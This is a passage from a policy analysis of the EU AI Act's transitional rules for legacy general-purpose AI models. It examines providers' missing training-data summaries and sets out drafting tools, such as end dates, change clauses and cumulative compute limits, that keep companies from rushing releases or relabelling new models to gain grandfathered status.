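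OpenAI did apply the Commission's idea of a model lifecycle to later releases. Its information about training data covers GPT-5.2 "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a later version built on GPT-5.2 may have no summary of its own. This makes a missing summary hard to interpret. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab wondered whether Luna was Sol's base model. If so, one summary might cover both. That would not make either a legacy model, because Luna is new.

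#### Anthropic's Claude 4 line

Anthropic's record is more suggestive. The AI Accountability Lab found no summaries for six models that followed the original Claude 4: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It found summaries for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and later generations.

One explanation is that Anthropic regards every model up to 4.6 as further development of models it was selling in May 2025. Under the same-model rule, all six would then have until August 2027. Anthropic may instead have started its summaries with the models that were current when the fines approached and never gone back to the older ones. The researchers may also have missed summaries that do exist. They say that summaries are very hard to find and that they came across Anthropic's page more or less by accident.

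The lab lists all six as models that need a summary now, so it rejects the first explanation, at least provisionally. Anthropic's publishing practice is also weak evidence against that explanation. The company publishes separate summaries, with different dates of placing on the market, for models in the same family, while Google uses one document for a whole family. The evidence is weak because models with separate summaries could still share a pre-training run.

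Anthropic's disclosures about training data do not establish whether it trained later Claude versions from scratch or continued training older models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 documentation, which describes public web data up to March 2025. Newer data in a later version would be consistent with either approach. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists "Not applicable" under model dependencies, which implies a new model but is less explicit than OpenAI's sentence. A completed form for Sonnet 4.5 would be far more useful, but it is among the forms nobody has found.

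#### Google's Gemini 2.5 line

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which creates and edits pictures, about two months after the general release of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The lab lists the image model's summary as missing, so it evidently doesn't consider the model a later stage of a legacy model. Google could argue that it is one, and the name at least fits that claim. Google has published a summary for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025.

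Google's models are harder to classify than OpenAI's because Google's documents cover broad groups of models. The AI Accountability Lab objects that the company describes categories such as the "Gemini Pro family" in a single summary, even where it trained the members quite differently. Legacy status depends on which training run produced a version, and readers cannot tell that from such a summary.

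### Disputes over GPT-5 and the missing claims

Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that providers might present hypothetical "4.5" or "3.1" releases as incremental updates to prolong their extra time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and a Gemini 3.1 model, which have those version numbers, are all on the list of missing summaries. The Gemini model is a poor example of the danger because Gemini 3 came out after the cut-off date and has no legacy status to pass on.

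GPT-5 was the first case to attract public attention. Five weeks after its launch, Uuk titled the 15 September 2025 issue of *The EU AI Act Newsletter* "Concerns Around GPT-5 Compliance". Some months later, Digital Watch reported that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had immediate obligations. The Commission, then, did not consider a model new just because it launched after 2 August.

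The AI Accountability Lab does not list GPT-5 among either the published summaries or the missing ones. The researchers may have considered it a version of a legacy model, but they give no reason for the omission, and they describe their analysis as preliminary. Some of its entries are also doubtful. The lab's page on GPT-5.5 gives the launch date of GPT-5, 7 August 2025, instead of April 2026. The list of missing summaries includes Palmyra X5, but the company Writer announced that model in April 2025, so its summary should not be due until 2027.

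OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not claim in any of these documents that a model launched after the cut-off date is a legacy model. They have little reason to say so publicly, because a provider that believes it has until 2027 can leave the summary unpublished and explain why only when the AI Office asks. Any claims of legacy status are probably in companies' confidential replies to the copyright requests the AI Office sent in late August 2026. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them that week, and none answered immediately.

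### Which legacy models will last until August 2027

Providers will retire many legacy models before they have to document them. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it 16 months later, in October 2025. It launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026. A model released on 1 August 2025, the last qualifying day, would be retired between December 2026 and June 2027 if it lasted about as long as these two. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after launch and before the transition period began.

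Retiring one version of a model does not necessarily end the developer's obligations for that model. If Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, Anthropic can retire the older version and still have the model on sale. It would then owe the full documentation in August 2027 for whichever version remained. A company that relies on the same-model rule to keep the later deadline must therefore still meet that deadline if any version remains on sale, whereas a company that does a new pre-training run for each model can avoid the obligations for its older models by retiring them.

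Open-weight models are the most likely to still be available at the deadline, because copies stay in circulation and publishers rarely take old files down. Some publishers have posted their summaries early. Hugging Face posted one for SmolLM3, which it had released three and a half weeks before the cut-off date. The AI Accountability Lab also lists summaries for about a dozen older Microsoft models, going back to Phi-1 from 2023, although none of these is due until 2027.

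Summaries published early have not always been fully transparent. The lab has so far graded only one of those older Microsoft summaries, Phi-4's, which received a D for transparency and the table's only F for usefulness. SmolLM3's summary received a B+ for both.

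## How drafters limit rushing and relabelling

Developers showed little sign of rushing their August 2025 launches, but the AI Act left them free to do so, and a future cut-off date may bring more expensive duties. Legislators can weaken the incentive to rush by making legacy status less valuable, or they can make the status harder to get and easier to lose. Article 111 already does some of this. The table summarises its current text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

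| Product | On the EU market before | Must comply by | Do later changes end legacy status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the EU's own large IT systems, such as its visa database | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | No rule |
| High-risk systems for private users | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No deadline | Yes, if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2030 | Yes, if the design changes significantly |
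| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No rule |
| Systems that generate text, images, sound or video | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | No rule |

Only high-risk systems for public authorities have both an end date and a change clause. General-purpose models have just the end date.

### An end date

An end date limits what a company can gain from an early release. Legacy status saved Lapwing's developer 18 months of compliance costs, or €1.8 million. A four-month transition period would have saved it at most €400,000, and probably less, because the developer would still have had to do the one-off work while Lapwing was on sale. That saving would not cover the cost of bringing a launch forward by three months, though bringing it forward by five days, at a cost of €150,000, might still be worthwhile. A false claim that a new model is a version of an old one also loses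 its value on the end date.

A fixed date is clear to everyone, so it creates little legal uncertainty. It does burden providers that need more time, such as a small company reconstructing the records of a 2023 model. If many of them are late, legislators may postpone the date, as they did for medical devices.

The shortest transition period in Article 111 is in paragraph 4, which gave providers of older systems four months to start marking AI-generated content in a form software can detect. Newer systems had to comply at once, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The Council had wanted six months for the older systems and Parliament three, according to a law firm's client alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

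Austria, Belgium, Greece, Poland and Spain opposed the six months and wanted no extra time at all. The Council circulated their comments in March 2026 in a working paper also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Poland called the issue a "key red line", because platforms and fact-checkers can use hidden marks to identify fakes. The governments were mainly concerned about deepfakes and public information, and did not raise the risk that companies would rush to release unmarked systems before August.

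In the same paper, Spain proposed ending legacy status for every high-risk system by 2 August 2030, the date by which public authorities' systems must comply. It argued that without a deadline, private systems would escape effective oversight unless somebody changed them. Under the proposal, a hiring system released on the last qualifying day would have had legacy status for two years and eight months instead of indefinitely. Spain described the deadline for private systems as highly desirable but not a red line, and the final law does not include it.

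### A delay for everyone

Legislators can also give old and new products the same deadline, so that a company gains nothing by releasing early. The 2026 amendment does this for two new bans, one on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, whether a system came out in 2024 or in October 2026. The drawback is that the delay also leaves people unprotected from new products.

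Austria suggested postponing only the penalties for breaking the high-risk rules. The rules would have applied on the original date, and authorities could have given guidance or ordered corrections before they could impose fines. Poland's fallback for content marking was similar, with three extra months to start marking and six months without penalties. This approach removes the cut-off between old and new products, but companies may ignore a duty until they can be fined for breaking it, as many AI developers did with their training summaries.

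Germany proposed that systems made exclusively for industrial use should have until 2 August 2027 to mark their output, regardless of when they were released. Companies would have had no reason to rush a release, but relabelling can involve a product's purpose as well as its age, and a company might have been tempted to sell a general image generator as an industrial tool.

### A cut-off date that moves with the rules

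Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 exempted more high-risk systems. It postponed the high-risk rules, and the new Article 111(2) ties the exemption cut-off to the date those rules start. The cut-off therefore moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and similar systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The lack of technical standards and national authorities was a good reason for a delay, but it does not justify permanently exempting a hiring system released in November 2027. By then the standards may be available, and the system's provider will have known the effective date for more than a year.

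The original Act treated AI in products differently. The rules for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2027, a year after the cut-off date, so a system released during that year could have been sold without complying at first but would have had to comply once the rules started. Legislators could have delayed the rules without moving the cut-off date. Some providers would then have had to redesign a recent product once the standards appeared, but they would have had warning, and nobody could have gained a permanent exemption by releasing a system in 2027.

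The EU's data protection authorities objected in 2021 to exempting systems already on the market. They recalled that objection in their opinion on the amendment, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply six months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, or twelve months after for AI in products, and no later than the two current dates. Because the grandfathering cut-off followed the start date, companies would not have known the last qualifying day until the Commission gave that confirmation. That would have made both rushing and compliance harder to plan.

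The Council's Presidency, the government that chairs its meetings, replaced the movable start date with fixed dates, citing legal certainty and predictability in an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026). The second compromise draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows the change in marked-up text. Both this draft and the third, which the Council of the EU circulated three weeks later, still tie the exemption to the start of the rules.

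A link of this kind saves legislators from amending two articles, but it enlarges the exemption every time they postpone the rules. It also makes the law harder to read. Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", although one section of that chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, as *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The phrase most sensibly means the date for the type of system concerned, but drafters could avoid the question by naming the dates.

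### A change clause

A change clause prevents providers from presenting a new product as an old one or rebuilding an old one while keeping its exemption. A provider that significantly changes the design of an exempt high-risk system after the cut-off must comply with all the rules, including a formal assessment before the system goes back on sale.

The wording is ambiguous. The preamble to the 2026 amendment protects a high-risk system "as long as the design … remains unchanged", so even a small change would end the protection, but the article itself mentions only significant changes. The article prevails because a preamble cannot override it. Recital 177 in the Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The definition of that term depends partly on whether the provider planned the change in its first conformity assessment, but a legacy system may never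 have had one.

The clause also counts only changes made on or after the cut-off date. A company can therefore redesign its hiring system in November 2027 and keep the exemption, as long as it then leaves the design alone.

Because a single significant change triggers every duty, companies may hold back improvements, as owners of American power plants did. The problem would be bigger for general-purpose models because developers update them so often. A provider might postpone a change that made a model safer if it could lose the later deadline by making it. Drafters can reduce this effect by applying the new duties only to what has changed, as the Commission does for outsiders who modify a model.

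Legislators did not copy the change clause for high-risk systems into Article 111(3). Its wording, "significant changes in their designs", would not have settled whether several months of further training on the same architecture counted as a design change. A clause for models needs some measure of change, and training compute is the easiest to calculate.

### Compute added up across versions

If a change clause applies to each update separately, a developer can stay under its limit by dividing a large upgrade into small ones. Suppose the limit for Heron is a third of its original 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25 FLOP. The developer plans 2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training and releases the result as five updates of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. No single update exceeds the limit, but the running total passes it with the third update, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

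The drafter also needs a fixed baseline, which the law can set by comparing the running total with the compute of the version on sale at the cut-off date. If it instead compared each update with the latest version's total, the limit would rise with every release, and three updates that each added just under a third would take Heron from 3 × 10^25 to about 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP without exceeding it.

California and New York already count later training towards their thresholds. The EU has no running total for original providers because the Commission dropped the compute limit that the AI Office proposed in April 2025.

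Compute is a less precise measure than it appears. If a developer's estimates of the compute used in the original and later training are off by the permitted 30% in opposite directions, later training that used a third of the original compute could be reported as anything from 18% to 62% of it. A compute limit also misses methods that use little compute but greatly improve a model, such as the reasoning training behind DeepSeek-R1.

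### A reference date already past

A legislator can set a cut-off date that has already passed when the rule becomes public, so no company can release a product to meet it. The 2009 American tobacco law used a date in February 2007.

Suppose EU legislators had chosen 1 December 2023 as the cut-off for general-purpose models, a week before negotiators reached their deal on the Act. Models already on sale that day would have had until August 2027 to comply, and later ones would have had to comply from 2 August 2025. Heron's developer would then have gained three days without duties by launching it on 30 July 2025 instead of in October.

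Companies could object that this is retroactive. A developer that released a model in March 2024 broke no rule, and it could not have known in November 2023 that it would lose two years over a few months' difference in timing. A law that attaches new consequences to a past release date seems to penalise the company for something it can no longer change.

The usual reply is that such a law regulates only future conduct. It sets conditions for supplying the model after 2 August 2025, which the developer can meet or avoid by withdrawing the model, and does not fine the developer for supplying it in 2024. The EU's Court of Justice makes a similar distinction. In *Westzucker* (1973) it held that new rules normally apply to the future effects of situations that arose under the old ones. In *Racke* (1979) it allowed a measure to take effect before its publication only exceptionally, where the measure's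 purpose required it and the measure respected legitimate expectations.

The reply is persuasive for duties that a provider can perform at any time, such as reporting incidents or securing its computers. It is weaker for duties that depend on how the provider collected its training data, because a condition on future sales then effectively penalises a past choice. A drafter who uses a past date therefore has more reason to include relief like the Commission's exemption from retraining.

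The cut-off date must also be recent enough to be fair. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so a cut-off in that month would have excluded developers from grandfathering without any warning. The publication date of a draft containing the rule is easier to defend, though companies that follow the negotiations closely may anticipate the draft.

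### A trigger at the start of training

California and New York attach duties to the start of a large training run, so a developer gains little by changing the release date.

The same event is a poor test for lighter treatment because it also protects models that are still in training. A better test is whether the large pre-training run finished before the cut-off date. This would exclude a half-trained snapshot that a developer sells in July and finishes training in the autumn.

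Outsiders cannot easily check when a run started or finished. A duty that begins with training can also be unfair to a company whose run fails, since it must prepare for a model it never sells. Legislators can reduce that burden by requiring only a notice at the start, as the EU does for systemic-risk models, and leaving most of the paperwork until release.

### A test of genuine supply

A drafter could block a token release, like the sale to a firm in Vienna, by requiring the provider to have supplied the model to unconnected customers on ordinary commercial terms for at least a month before the cut-off. America's tobacco law has a similar test. When a manufacturer compares a new product with an older one, the older one must have been on the market in February 2007 for more than test marketing.

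The EU's rule for high-risk systems is much looser, since a single unit is enough to qualify for the exemption. For example, one sale of a diagnostic system to a private clinic on 1 August 2028 could exempt every later copy indefinitely.

A precise test gives companies more certainty but is easier to get around, since a developer can arrange for two small customers to pay the list price for a month. A general ban on artificial arrangements is harder to get around, but companies cannot be sure in advance what it covers. Either rule can also exclude an honest business, such as a specialist developer that supplies a real product to only one customer, perhaps its main investor.

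Drafters could make later disputes easier to settle by requiring providers to register their legacy models within a few weeks of the cut-off. Each entry would give the date of first supply and a digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can calculate from the model file and that changes if the file does. The regulator would then have evidence from around the cut-off, whereas the FDA started asking e-cigarette makers for proof two years later.

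The Commission proposed that providers who considered their systems exempt from the high-risk rules should no longer have to register them. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), two EU data protection bodies, warned in a press release that this would give providers "an undesirable incentive" to claim exemptions improperly and avoid public scrutiny. Legislators kept the registration duty but shortened the form. Providers who claim legacy status for a general-purpose model do not have to register that claim.

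### Minimum duties during the transition

A transition period can postpone some duties while others apply immediately. Notifying the regulator, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft are the best candidates for immediate application because they need no old records. The EU's medical device rules take this approach. Makers of legacy devices must already follow the new regulation's requirements on reporting incidents and monitoring products after sale. They also had to meet interim deadlines, including one for certification applications.

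Under Article 111(2), the Act's bans apply to older high-risk systems, but its other duties for high-risk systems do not. Article 111(3) postpones every duty for older models.

Minimum duties would not have stopped a last-minute rush in 2025. If they made up €30,000 of Lapwing's monthly €100,000, legacy status would still have saved its developer €1.26 million over 18 months, far more than the cost of launching five days early. The main benefit of minimum duties is limiting the harm from a rushed model. For example, the developer would have had to tell the AI Office if somebody stole the model in 2026.

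Legal certainty would fall only slightly if the law lists the duties. Small providers would get less relief, and the AI Office would receive notices about old and new models at the same time. But a provider can write a notice in a few hours, which is a much smaller burden than preparing a full set of documents.

### Limits on stockpiling

Under Part 1068 of the US Environmental Protection Agency's regulations, a manufacturer of equipment such as tractors may use up its normal inventory of engines built before a new standard takes effect, but it may not stockpile them to get around the standard. In the regulation's example, a company that usually keeps a month's supply may order another month's supply just before the change and install those engines afterwards.

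The rule stops manufacturers from hoarding engines but does not make them scrap engines they bought in good faith. It depends on what is normal for each company, which can be hard to establish for a new or fast-growing business. It also does not stop customers from buying finished machines early, as American trucking companies probably did before the 2007 standards.

The AI Act has no such limit for exempt systems. A limit based on stock would make little sense for software, because a provider can make a new copy whenever a customer orders one.

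An AI developer could stockpile models instead of copies. In July 2025 it might have sold access to ten unfinished models, each to a single customer, and decided later which ones to develop. A drafter could prevent this by ending a model's legacy status once it has been off the market for, say, six months, or by limiting each company's legacy status to the models it normally offered. The first option is easier to apply but, unless the law made an exception, would penalise a provider that withdrew a model to fix a safety problem.

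### An illustrative alternative to Article 111(3)

Legislators could have combined several of these tools in 2024. The following clause is invented:

> A provider that supplied a general-purpose model to unconnected customers in the Union, on ordinary commercial terms, throughout July 2025 shall comply with this Regulation for that model by 2 August 2027. It shall, however, notify systemic-risk models and report serious incidents from 2 August 2025. The 2027 date shall not apply to a version of the model if the total compute used by anyone for further training behind that version exceeds one third of the compute used for the model as supplied in July 2025. Whoever releases such a version shall comply from the day of its release.

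Adopting it now would be unfair to providers that relied on the Commission's guidelines, and only eight months of the transition period remain, so it is more useful as a template for a future cut-off date.

The table applies the clause to four cases, on the assumption that Wren, which took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, had been on ordinary sale since spring 2025. Its limit for further training is then about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

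| Case | Article 111(3), as the Commission reads it | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer sells access to one firm on 30 July 2025 and launches publicly in October | Probably a legacy model | New model; no later deadline |
| Wren's developer adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 | Same model; 2027 deadline | All duties from release, including those for systemic risk |
| Wren's developer adds 10^23 FLOP to correct errors | Same model; 2027 deadline | 2027 deadline, unless earlier updates have nearly used up the limit |
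| An outsider adds 10^24 FLOP to Wren | No new provider, if the outsider can find out or estimate Wren's compute | Depends on how much training others have already added |

The clause excludes the token release, but it also excludes a genuine public launch on 30 July, whose provider would have only three days to comply. A developer that planned further ahead could still qualify by signing up two small customers at the end of June. In effect, the clause moves the cut-off date a month earlier and makes it harder to qualify.

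The clause works well for the heavily retrained Wren, which becomes a systemic-risk model and has to comply as one. But if the developer adds only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, Wren stays within the limit while its total rises to 1.05 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission and report incidents, but the risk assessment can wait until August 2027. Drafters could add a sentence that ends the later deadline whenever a model crosses the threshold. Even with that sentence, the clause would not count the compute used to train a newer model that the developer used to teach Wren.

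The minor update normally keeps the later deadline, as it should. But if earlier updates already add up to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a small correction using another 10^23 FLOP takes the total past the limit and makes every duty apply. If the correction would make Wren safer, the developer has a reason to delay it. An exception for safety training would help, but developers and the AI Office would argue about which training qualified.

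The clause treats the outsider worst. If Wren's developer has already added 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the outsider's 10^24 takes the total to 3 × 10^24, and the outsider must comply from the day it releases its version, even though it has added only an eighth of Wren's original compute. It also may not know how much the developer had added. The law could require developers to publish a running total of added compute. Counting only the outsider's own training would be fairer to it, but several companies could then divide a large upgrade among themselves and all stay below the limit.
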